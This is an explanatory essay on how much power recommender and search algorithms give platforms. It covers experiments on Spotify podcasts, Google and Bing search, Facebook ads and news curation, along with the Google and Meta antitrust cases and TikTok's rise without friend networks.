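Personalised recommendations have a much larger effect when compared with a weaker baseline. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The control group saw the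 ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent and the share of users who streamed at least one podcast by 36.3 percent. The increase in streams came entirely from new listeners. The researchers estimate that people who would have tried a podcast with or without personalisation streamed slightly fewer with it. This may be partly because the row of suggestions disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so it could not keep suggesting more.

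To measure the variety of what each person heard, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of someone's listening falls into one category and rises as it spreads evenly over more:

entropy = −sum over categories of (share of listening × ln(share of listening))

Someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower in the personalised group, meaning that their listening was narrower on average. That comparison is not fully random, because personalisation also changed who became a listener. A separate estimate for people who would have listened anyway showed a similar fall of 11.3 percent. Differences between listeners also grew by about 6 percent on the researchers' measure, so their tastes overlapped less.

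The personalised recommendations raised podcast streams from the home screen by 55.8 percent and streams from other parts of the app, such as search, by 10.5 percent. After the experiment ended, the effects on listening and variety shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. The amount of podcast material on the home screen also varied in the following months, which makes the speed of the decline hard to interpret. Still, there is little sign that two weeks of personalised suggestions gave people a lasting habit, so a firm that wants the extra listening apparently has to keep making the recommendations.

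The 28.9 percent here and the roughly 1 percent at Kuaishou measure different things. Spotify counted podcast streams by people new to podcasts, while Kuaishou counted all the time people spent in the app. The Spotify figure is also a gain over suggesting podcasts popular with the person's demographic group, so it leaves out whatever those simpler suggestions achieved.

### Performative power

An A/B test measures the effect of one change. To describe how much a firm could change behaviour if it chose to, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that covers every change open to the firm:

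P = sup over f in F of [ (1/|U|) × sum over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] ]

Here U is a group of people and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as deploying a different ranking model. Person u's behaviour is z(u) now and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and "sup" means, in effect, the largest value that any action can produce. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm can cause.

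Suppose a video platform could change its ranking in two ways. One would raise every user's viewing of political videos by 2 minutes a day. The other would raise viewing by 10 minutes a day for half the users and lower it by 10 minutes for the rest. The second change would leave average viewing the same but shift each person's viewing by 10 minutes, so the platform's performative power over this behaviour is 10 minutes a day.

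A platform's power, P, depends on which people, actions and behaviour the investigator chooses. It might have great power over the next video someone watches and almost none over how that person votes. The investigator does not need to test every action, because the effect of any single one is a lower bound on P.

A firm with performative power can make predictions by learning what people already tend to do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. For example, a video platform could reward creators who always make the same kind of video, because their audiences are easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a firm's average prediction error by at most 4 × L × P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most the error can change when the data change by one unit. If P is zero, the firm can do no better than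 learn. A high P means that the firm could gain by steering people, not that it is doing so.

A recommender can steer people's behaviour without anyone intending it to. A firm that uses A/B tests to maximise watch time will keep whichever version wins, even if it wins by changing people's habits. Ordinary retraining can also reinforce a model's own effects. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. The prominent display makes a click more likely, and the click then appears to confirm the prediction. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that looks best on the data it helped to produce, even though another model would do better if the firm deployed it. In the paper's theory, retraining is sure to settle only if people's behaviour does not react too strongly to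 changes in the model.

### Why personalisation adds power and competition removes it

Hardt and colleagues study what makes performative power larger or smaller with a simple model of people, such as content creators, who change something about themselves to satisfy an algorithm. If a recommendation is worth $100 to a creator and the best alternative is worth $70, the creator will spend up to $30 on changing a video so that the platform recommends it. The platform's power over creators therefore depends on how much better it is than their other options, and it has no power if it is no better.

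A platform that applies one rule to everybody cannot push every creator to that limit. A rule that recommends only videos longer than ten minutes has no effect on a creator who already makes them, while a creator whose videos last one minute may decide the change is not worth making. If the platform can set a separate rule for each creator, it can ask each for the largest change that creator would accept. Full personalisation therefore gives the platform the most performative power possible in this model. This result describes what a platform could do, and does not imply that every personalised feed pushes people to their limits.

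Competition reduces a platform's performative power, which is its ability to steer creators. If two platforms offer the same benefit and creators always choose the easier one, each platform gains by asking for slightly less than the other, until neither can ask for less without losing money. Neither can then ask for more, because its creators would leave. Both therefore have zero performative power if we count only actions that do not lose them money. Similarly, two sellers of identical goods undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit.

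Real platforms rarely meet those conditions. A creator with a million followers on YouTube cannot take them all to TikTok overnight, and the two apps are not perfect substitutes. The model predicts that such obstacles leave each platform with some power, but the amount has to be measured.

### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, took such a measurement on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They had in mind an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers wrote a browser extension that could alter the results page in the roughly 40 milliseconds before it became visible. For each query, the extension randomly left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping the first two ordinary results or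 hiding ads and shopping boxes. It recorded the position of each click but not the query or the site.

The researchers personally recruited 85 participants for the experiment, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024. They discarded the data from each person's first four days, when people might have been paying unusual attention to the results, which left 45,625 clicks. Almost 99 percent of these were on Google.

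Google's first result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24 percent, a loss of 44 percent of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half. That drop is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on the first result, since Google could make larger changes than the extension did. The loss was greater when ads and shopping boxes also appeared. For the roughly 3 percent of queries that normally produced a shopping box, the first result lost 66 percent of its clicks when it was moved down one place with ads and boxes above it, compared with when neither change was made. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but there were too few data for a precise estimate.

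The 85 acquaintances who took part were not a representative sample of search users, but the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom, which makes it less likely that the participants were unusual.

The extension redirected these clicks without machine learning. In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. Much of the power therefore comes from controlling a page that people read from the top. Google's ranking also affected clicks, because its usual first result drew more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

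The changes were also small enough that participants in an early trial did not appear to notice them. The Commission's investigation had included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because the results became noticeably worse for users. A search engine can probably shift many clicks by rearranging its results slightly, but larger changes would give people a reason to switch to another.

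## Where these systems beat people and where they do not

The optimistic reading concerns narrow systems that are far better than people at what they do. A system may be better because it judges a single case more accurately, makes the same judgement billions of times a day at almost no cost, or is more effective at changing what people want or buy. It may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that can predict exactly who is about to buy a coat may be unable to persuade anyone else to buy one.

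### Judging one person at a time

The best-known comparison concerns personality. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used data from 86,220 Facebook volunteers who had answered a 100-question personality test and shared their Likes. A model learned which Likes went with which traits. Liking Salvador Dalí, for example, went with openness. Friends and relatives answered a ten-question version of the test about some of the same people. The model's estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for friends, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

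The model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse, according to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge summary of the study. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a typical spouse would still have beaten the model.

The model's predictions accounted for 31 percent of the variation in test scores and the friends' judgments for 24 percent (the squares of their correlations), so both missed most of what the test measured. The comparison also favored the model, which had learned from thousands of people's answers to the same test, while the friends had ten questions and no practice. Accuracy was judged against people's own answers, so a friend who saw through someone's flattering view of themselves would have counted as wrong. These advantages don't fully explain the result, because the model also did better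 than the human judges at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health. It predicted some outcomes better than people's own test scores did.

The lead may also depend on the model and data. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes an earlier study of over 58,000 Facebook users in which the correlations for personality were between 0.29 and 0.43. Friends who scored 0.49 would apparently have beaten that model.

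Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Making sense of recommendations* that a recommender predicted which jokes someone would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. In one of their experiments, described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in a Valley News column (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender also worked from four ratings, but it could draw on ratings of the same jokes from 454 people.

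*It's No Joke* reports a test with 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for over five years. The algorithm picked the jokes people found funniest 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for their partners. That lead is small given that the algorithm had hundreds of people's ratings to draw on, and it can disappear for people with unusual tastes. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which even complete strangers could do better than automated recommenders for such people, perhaps because the data contained few others like them.

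News editors are harder to beat because they choose stories for a living. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment on a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. Each time a reader opened the homepage, the site randomly showed either the editor's order, which was the same for everyone, or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and other readers' current clicks. It chose from about 80 articles that the editors had already put on the page, so it did only part of an editor's job.

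Across all visits, the algorithm's choice got 1.1 percent fewer clicks than the editor's. But when the researchers compared visits by the same reader with and without the algorithm, its choice got about 4 percent more. People who came only once drop out of that second comparison, and the algorithm had no personal data on them. The amount of data made a large difference:

- For readers with up to about three past visits, the editor did better.
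- For readers with 50 past visits, the algorithm got 18.5 percent more clicks, and further visits added little.
- When a coding error cut off new personal data for a week, the algorithm fell behind the editor.

The editor also did better on days of surprising news, when past clicks are a poor guide. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (Kizielewicz, 2023) reports that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 percent.

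These margins are all much smaller than the gap between a chess program and a grandmaster. The algorithms were much simpler than the transformers that now rank ads and posts, so the lead has probably grown. But some of what a person does next depends on things that logs don't record, which limits how well any person or machine can predict it.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for cases where a system must infer from behaviour a state of mind that the data do not record. One of their examples is a smart pantry whose maker wants the owner to enjoy it in the long term. If the pantry restocked whatever disappeared fastest, it might fill with crisps that the owner was trying to give up.

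Recommenders also have difficulty with tastes that take years to form. Many rock listeners found hip-hop abrasive at first, and a recommender that tested it on them for a few weeks might have stopped recommending it. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a researcher named Knight's mathematical model of this problem. The model involved no human participants, so it shows how the problem could happen but not how often it does. A human editor or disc jockey can decide to keep playing something that listeners do not like yet.

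### Judging a billion people a day

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) estimate in *Close Enough* that Facebook probably runs billions of ad auctions every day. If there were only one billion, and each needed predictions for a thousand ads, it would take about 35 million people to do the work by hand, each making one judgement a second for eight hours a day. At $15 an hour, the thousand judgements for one auction would cost just over $4, while the ad space might earn two cents. If one worker made them all, the user would wait 17 minutes for the ad.

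No firm would try to have people make a separate choice for each user. Without the software, it would choose one thing for everybody, or a few things for large groups, as newspapers and broadcasters have always done. Ananya Sen, one of the researchers on the German experiment, told Kizielewicz that human experts "cannot make individual recommendations at scale". The value of scale is therefore how much better a separate choice for each person is than one good choice for everybody.

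Personalisation's advantage is substantial but not overwhelming. *AI and Personalization*, a review by Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan, reports that personalising the news on Microsoft's MSN site raised the click-through rate by 25 to 30 percent over the editors' ordering. Spotify's personalised podcast suggestions produced a similar gain over its lists of popular podcasts. An editor who makes one choice for millions of readers, with no personal data about any of them, still gets most of the clicks that a personalised system would.

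Small advantages add up when each judgement takes little effort. The fourth place on the German homepage received about 3 percent of the site's roughly 120 million monthly clicks, so a 4 percent improvement there would bring about 144,000 more a month. No editor could gain those clicks by considering each reader separately, and the same software could then rearrange the rest of the page.

These systems are superhuman in scale, as are pocket calculators and automatic telephone exchanges. Those machines also did work that no workforce could match in speed or cost, without deep insight into the people they served. A recommender needs some insight, because a billion random guesses would be worthless. But it does not need to understand anyone better than their friends do, because friends are not available to choose each video.

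### Predicting a purchase and causing one

An advertiser wants sales that it would not otherwise have made. For one person, the effect of an ad is:

effect of the ad = chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it

An ad auction that ranks by predicted conversions uses only the chance that a person will buy after seeing the ad, and ignores the chance that they would have bought anyway. Suppose the ad raises a regular customer's chance of buying from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, and a newcomer's from 1 percent to 2 percent. The system will prefer the regular customer. If it shows the ad to a thousand regulars, it can report 101 purchases, of which the ad caused one. Showing it to a thousand newcomers would produce only 20 purchases, but the ad would have caused ten of them.

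Better prediction does not always make personalisation worthwhile. Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan imagine a case in which age fully determines how people respond to ads, but everyone prefers ad A to ad B. A model that used age would predict responses very well, but the firm would gain nothing by personalising because it should show everyone ad A. Their review also found that many methods of personalising discounts and free trials did worse than giving everyone the same offer. Promotions often have such small effects that a model has trouble learning whom they influence.

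eBay found out how misleading clicks could be by switching off some of its search ads. The experiments, by the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, showed that ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, because people clicked on the ordinary link instead. On other searches, the ads did bring in new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative. eBay was already a household name, so the result need not hold for a small shop that nobody has heard of.

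Facebook offers advertisers an A/B test that withholds the ad from a control group. Whenever the ad wins an auction for someone in that group, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead.

Gordon and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, analysed 663 of these tests from the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median test lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. The researchers then ignored the control groups and tried to estimate the same effects by comparing people who had seen the ad with people who had not, as an advertiser without a test would have to do. They tried two statistical methods of adjusting for differences between the groups. One used machine learning, and the other matched people who had been about equally likely to see the ad.

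| Action | Median increase in randomised tests | Median estimate with machine learning | Median estimate with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps such as purchases, the two median estimates of an ad's effect were about five and thirteen times the experimental result. The researchers had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than advertisers normally have, and still could not remove the error. Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and people who use Facebook heavily tend to be more active elsewhere online. People who see an ad would therefore have bought more than others even without it, which can make a well-targeted ad look persuasive.

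The 5 percent median for final steps means that for every 100 people who would have bought or registered without the ad, about 105 did so with it. An increase this small may still be profitable. If 2 percent of people would have bought anyway, a 5 percent increase brings one extra sale per thousand people. If that sale earns $30, the campaign makes money as long as reaching those thousand people costs less than $30. The tests measured only the increase in sales and other actions, so they don't show how many of the campaigns were profitable.

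Profit is much harder to measure. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. According to a World Bank blog post, a typical experiment included more than a million customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of zero could therefore have been consistent with a 50 percent loss or a 50 percent profit.

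Individual purchases vary so much that an ad's effect on sales is hard to measure. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 each during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. Lewis and Rao found that a standard deviation ten times the average was common. If the ads cost 10 cents a person and half of every extra dollar in sales is profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises average spending by 20 cents. With a million people in each group, the margin of error on that increase is about 28 cents either way, so a campaign that broke even could appear to have a return anywhere from -140 to 140 percent. To reduce the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way, the advertiser would need about 190 million people in each group.

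Sceptics take such results as evidence that firms buy ads largely on faith. Tim Hwang made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), which compares online advertising to the overvalued mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Firms Buy Ads* similarly concludes from Lewis and Rao that firms "almost never have enough data to justify their belief that ads work".

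But a return that is too uncertain to measure may still be positive. The 2013 draft of the same research, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, notes that even a small effect on sales can make a campaign profitable, because each ad costs so little. In the Facebook tests, the median campaign did increase sales and other actions, which is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical claim. Those tests may make advertising look somewhat more effective than it is, because they covered only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to run experiments.

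The returns on television advertising are also doubtful. A University of Chicago study of television advertising by 288 brands found that at least 11.2 percent of them had a clearly positive long-term return, according to AdExchanger's *How often does advertising really pay off*. More than two thirds had a positive return in at least some of the calculations. The sceptics' strongest case is against the reports advertisers receive, which can show several times the sales that the ads caused.

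None of these trials compared ads with a human salesperson, who might well persuade a larger share of people but could speak to only a few dozen a day. A typical increase of 5 percent in purchases and other final steps is useful to a shop, but it is not evidence of superhuman persuasion. The platform can earn a great deal without persuading people that well. In an auction based on predicted conversions, a regular customer who was going to buy anyway is worth more than a newcomer whom the ad might win over, and the platform collects the money for as long as the advertiser cannot tell which purchases the ad caused.

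## Google: better results, paid defaults or habit

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithms may explain much of that share if people choose Google because its results are better. But if people use Google because it came with the browser, a merely competent search engine might have kept most of those users.

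Economists, regulators and Google itself have offered four explanations:

- Google's results are better than its rivals'.
- Google has more data, which improves its results and so attracts more searches.
- Google is the default on most browsers and phones, either because it owns the browser or because it pays the company that does.
- Most people have never seriously tried another search engine and think the others are worse than they are.

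These explanations overlap. Someone who prefers Google and also has it as the default might keep using it even if one of those reasons went away.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues used a field experiment to separate the explanations. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The results are based on the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google at the start.

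The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or to one of three treatments:

- **Active choice.** Participants said which search engine they wanted as their default and got step-by-step help in setting it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Bing.
- **Paid trial.** The researchers offered participants money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. For $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing after the payments ended.
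- **Changed default.** The researchers offered participants $10 to make Bing their default for two days and gave them no instructions about what to do afterwards. Of the 81 percent who accepted, 66 percent were using Bing a week later and 46 percent after two months.

Almost nobody in the active-choice group left Google, which suggests that few people wanted to leave but could not be bothered to change a setting. Yet a third of the people who had spent two weeks with Bing chose to stay with it, with the same help and no more money on offer. The difference must come from the experience of using Bing. When the researchers later asked some of those who had stayed why, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, so the trial seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs and started a new habit.

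The changed default worked partly through inattention. After four weeks, Bing had about 40 percent of searches in the changed-default group, including those by people who had refused the offer, compared with 22 percent in the paid-trial group. People in the paid trial had to choose again, while those with a changed default had to remember to switch back. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch or that switching was too much trouble, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

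Bing's own users behaved differently. When they had to choose, 14 percent moved to Google. Being paid to use Google for two weeks did not make them noticeably more likely to choose it, apparently because they already knew what it was like. These estimates are rough because there were only 65 Bing users.

The size of the payment also mattered. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31 percent of a group's searches for two weeks, so many people must be nearly indifferent between the two search engines. But an offer of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74 percent, so a sizeable minority must strongly prefer Google.

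### Turning Bing's results upside down

For half of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page. They were not told. Clicks on the top result fell from about 24 percent of searches to about 8 percent, and these people rated Bing's results as less relevant than the other participants did. But when they chose a search engine at the end of the two weeks, Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower than in the other group, with a margin of error running from no loss to a loss of about 9 points.

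Rearranging a page can therefore move many clicks, as the earlier experiment on Google's results also found, without driving many people to another search engine. One reason may be that the right link was still on the page, only lower down. A search engine that failed to find it would probably lose more users. Another reason may be that, before the trial, Google users expected Bing's results to be almost as poor as the reversed ones turned out to be.

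Google's own tests support the same conclusion. In *United States v. Google*, the search monopoly case the Justice Department brought in 2020, the trial court found in 2024 that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This could mean that its users are captive, or that its results are already better than most searches require. Either way, a rival that only matched Google's ranking would have trouble winning users.

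### From the experiment to the market

To estimate what would happen in the wider market, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which some people never reconsider their default and the rest choose whichever search engine they think is better. In simplified form:

share of the non-default engine = (1 − share who never reconsider) × share of the others who think it worth switching

An estimated 34 percent of people never reconsider which search engine they use. Avoiding the effort of changing the setting is worth less than a cent. The median user of Chrome, Google's browser, would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent difference is enough to change many people's choice, because so many are close to indifferent between the two.

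The table shows the model's results for Google and Bing on American desktop computers. The last column gives an estimate of how much better or worse off users would be.

| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without effort | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Both of the above | 75.8% | $5.92 |
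| Chrome users must choose when they install the browser | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

Attention alone slightly raises Google's share, because more people would leave Bing on Edge, Microsoft's browser, than would leave Google on Chrome. Correct beliefs alone lower Google's share by about 9 points. Together, correct beliefs and attention lower it by 13 points and raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent.

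Google would still have three quarters of the market if everybody knew both products and chose freely. In the model, that remaining lead comes from preference, but preference includes much more than ranking. People may like the layout, trust the name or feel comfortable with a page they have used for fifteen years, and two weeks with Bing is short by comparison. The reversed results suggest that ranking may be a fairly small part of what they like.

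In the model, with both algorithms unchanged, Google's share falls from 89 percent under present defaults to 50 percent if every browser starts with Bing. The $73 loss with Bing as the default falls on people who strongly prefer Google but never get round to changing the setting.

The study covers only desktop users of Chrome and Edge, so it leaves out phones and Apple's Safari browser, where Google pays to be the default. Switching could be harder on a phone. The participants were also younger and better educated than the average American adult, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The model also doesn't account for how Google might respond, such as by showing fewer ads if Bing began to gain users.

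The researchers disclose ties to Google and Microsoft. Three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. However, the researchers registered their plan for the main experimental analysis before collecting data.

### How much search data improves results

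Google argues that extra data soon stops helping. The main objection is that many searches are for rare queries, where a few more clicks might be useful. Over 12 months, nearly 39 percent of Bing searches were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times.

Allcott and colleagues tested this with 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of in the previous year. They tracked the CTR of the top result as people began to enter each query. The raw figures would have been misleading because the people entering a query, and what they want from it, can change over time. When a news story breaks, for example, the first people to search for it may click more than later ones, who only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in CTR that they could trace to a change in the top result.

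The estimates imply that more data improves click-through rate (CTR) with diminishing returns, as each doubling of the number of searches adds roughly half a percentage point to a query's CTR. If Bing had Google's data, its average CTR would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Sharing the data would leave market shares almost unchanged, since better results led few users in the experiment to switch search engines.

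Other estimates are of similar size and don't suggest that Allcott and colleagues missed a very large effect. Allcott and colleagues compare their model with a 2017 study by He and colleagues, in which going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised CTR by about 2 points. The model gives a rise of 1.5 points. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 in the model.

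Their calculation still depends on strong assumptions. It extrapolates from new queries to popular ones, and it assumes that more searches for a query affect clicks only by changing the results and their order. It also concerns Bing, which already has an enormous number of searches. A start-up would have to double its searches many times to reach Bing's level, so a lack of data could be a serious barrier to new search engines even if it explains little of Google's lead over Microsoft.

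The 2024 judgment gave data more weight than the study did. The court found that Google's much larger volume of searches helped it improve its results and that its default contracts kept that volume from rivals. The economists asked a narrower question, how many users would switch to Bing if it received the data now, which may partly explain the difference.

### How search revenue pays for defaults

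According to the court's findings, Google was paying about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Nearly everyone would choose Google anyway, which makes the payments puzzling. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the default keeps people from trying Bing and finding out that they might like it. It also retains the third of users who never reconsider their search engine, whichever one they would prefer.

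The payments are mostly shares of advertising revenue, so the search engine that earns the most per search has an advantage. Suppose Google earns $30 from a thousand searches on a phone and gives the phone's maker half, or $15. A rival with fewer advertisers and a weaker ad system earns $20 from the same searches. It would have to give the maker 75 percent of that revenue to match Google's payment.

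The rival would do worse in practice, because some users would switch back to Google on their own. If half the users did, the rival would handle only 500 of the thousand searches and earn $10. Even if it gave all of that to the phone maker, the phone maker would earn less than with Google as the default, provided that Google pays nothing when it is not the default.

Better click predictions raise Google's revenue from each search, as the auction arithmetic showed. That revenue helps Google outbid its rivals for the default, even if the predictions don't improve the search results. But having many competing advertisers and users who will return also helps Google outbid them, so the $26 billion doesn't measure the value of prediction alone.

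### What the courts have changed

In September 2025 the judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine. If Allcott and colleagues are right, the data sharing will do little for Bing, while the payments protect Google's default placement, which matters more.

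Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that without a ban on these payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google says it won by offering a better product. Its lawyers wrote, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

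The two sides jointly asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google contends the government's proposals go further than the judge intended.

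A second case, in Virginia, concerns the software that sells ad space on other companies' websites. Google owns both AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space, and DFP, the program many publishers use to manage it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes how Google also used dozens of policies to put competitors at a disadvantage and overcharge publishers.

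One of those policies, "Last Look", used Google's control of the publisher's software to let AdX see the best rival offer before it bid. If another exchange offered $5.00 for a space that an AdX buyer valued at $7.00, AdX could win with $5.01, even if it was no better at predicting who would click.

The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and DFP. She refused in September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She also declined to make Google publish the code behind DFP's auctions (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Her order instead requires AdX to send live bids to competing publisher software and to work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system (Department of Justice, 2026). Google must also share data and stop favouring itself in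 bidding.

The department called this a victory and said it was still considering its options. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google is appealing in this case too and wants to pause a related trial that publishers have brought in New York. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company.

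### The early lead and the money that followed

Google had none of these defences when it began in 1998. It had no browser, phone software or advertising business, while Yahoo and AltaVista already had large audiences. It did have PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. People switched to Google because its results were better. But PageRank calculated a score from the web's links instead of learning from examples of what people clicked, so it was not machine learning in the usual sense.

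Early on, learned click prediction contributed most through ads, where it helped Google earn more from each search. The profits helped pay for Chrome, Android and the default contracts. How much credit each factor deserves is a judgement, because nobody can rerun those years with a worse ad model. Most likely, a better search algorithm won Google its first large audience, ad prediction and a growing number of advertisers turned that audience into revenue, and that money paid for much of the protection Google has today. On American desktops, better ranking now probably explains less of Google's market share than defaults and familiarity do.

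Money and defaults alone would not have been enough. In the early 2000s Microsoft was far richer than Google and owned Internet Explorer, the browser nearly everyone used. It promoted its own search engine through the browser, but people went to Google anyway.

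## Meta and TikTok: friend networks or better ranking

Google won its first audience with a better algorithm. People usually explain Facebook's rise much less by its algorithms than by its friend networks, saying that users joined because their friends had and that a rival could not offer them the same friends. TikTok is the best test of that explanation because it entered the United States in 2018 without knowing who was friends with whom. It showed people videos by strangers and drew much of their time away from Facebook and Instagram.

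### Joining where one's friends are

Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004 and to the public in 2006. By the end of 2011 it had almost 850 million monthly users, according to *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in an antitrust case against Meta.

Facebook's network effect worked through friendships, because each new member made the site more useful mainly to people who knew them. If a rival signed up a random 1 percent of the population, someone with 200 Facebook friends could expect to find two of them there. Even a far better ranking model would have only those two friends' posts to rank. A new site can get around this by recruiting whole circles of friends at once, as Facebook did when it spread from college to college, but that is harder once those circles already use another site.

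The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought the case. Its *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) cites the example of Google+, a social network that Google launched in 2011. Google had plenty of money and engineers, but Google+ failed because, in words the memorandum quotes, "my friends are on Facebook so I don't need to go anywhere else".

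A few apps grew quickly anyway. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, refused Facebook's $6 billion offer. The FTC quotes internal messages giving "neutralize a potential competitor" as a reason for buying Instagram, and other messages describing the risk that WhatsApp would build a social network as "the biggest threat we have ever faced as a company".

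### How TikTok did without friends

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, shows videos that a recommender expects the viewer to like, whoever made them. In the United States, the rival that signs up 1 percent of the population would have more than 3 million users. If one in a hundred of them posts a video each day, the recommender can choose from over 30,000 new videos a day for the woman, even though she knows only two of the app's users. If the recommender is good enough, she can enjoy the app on her first evening.

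TikTok has a network effect of its own, because creators prefer an app with many viewers and viewers prefer one with many creators. But a viewer can join without persuading friends to join too, which makes it much easier for a new app to get started.

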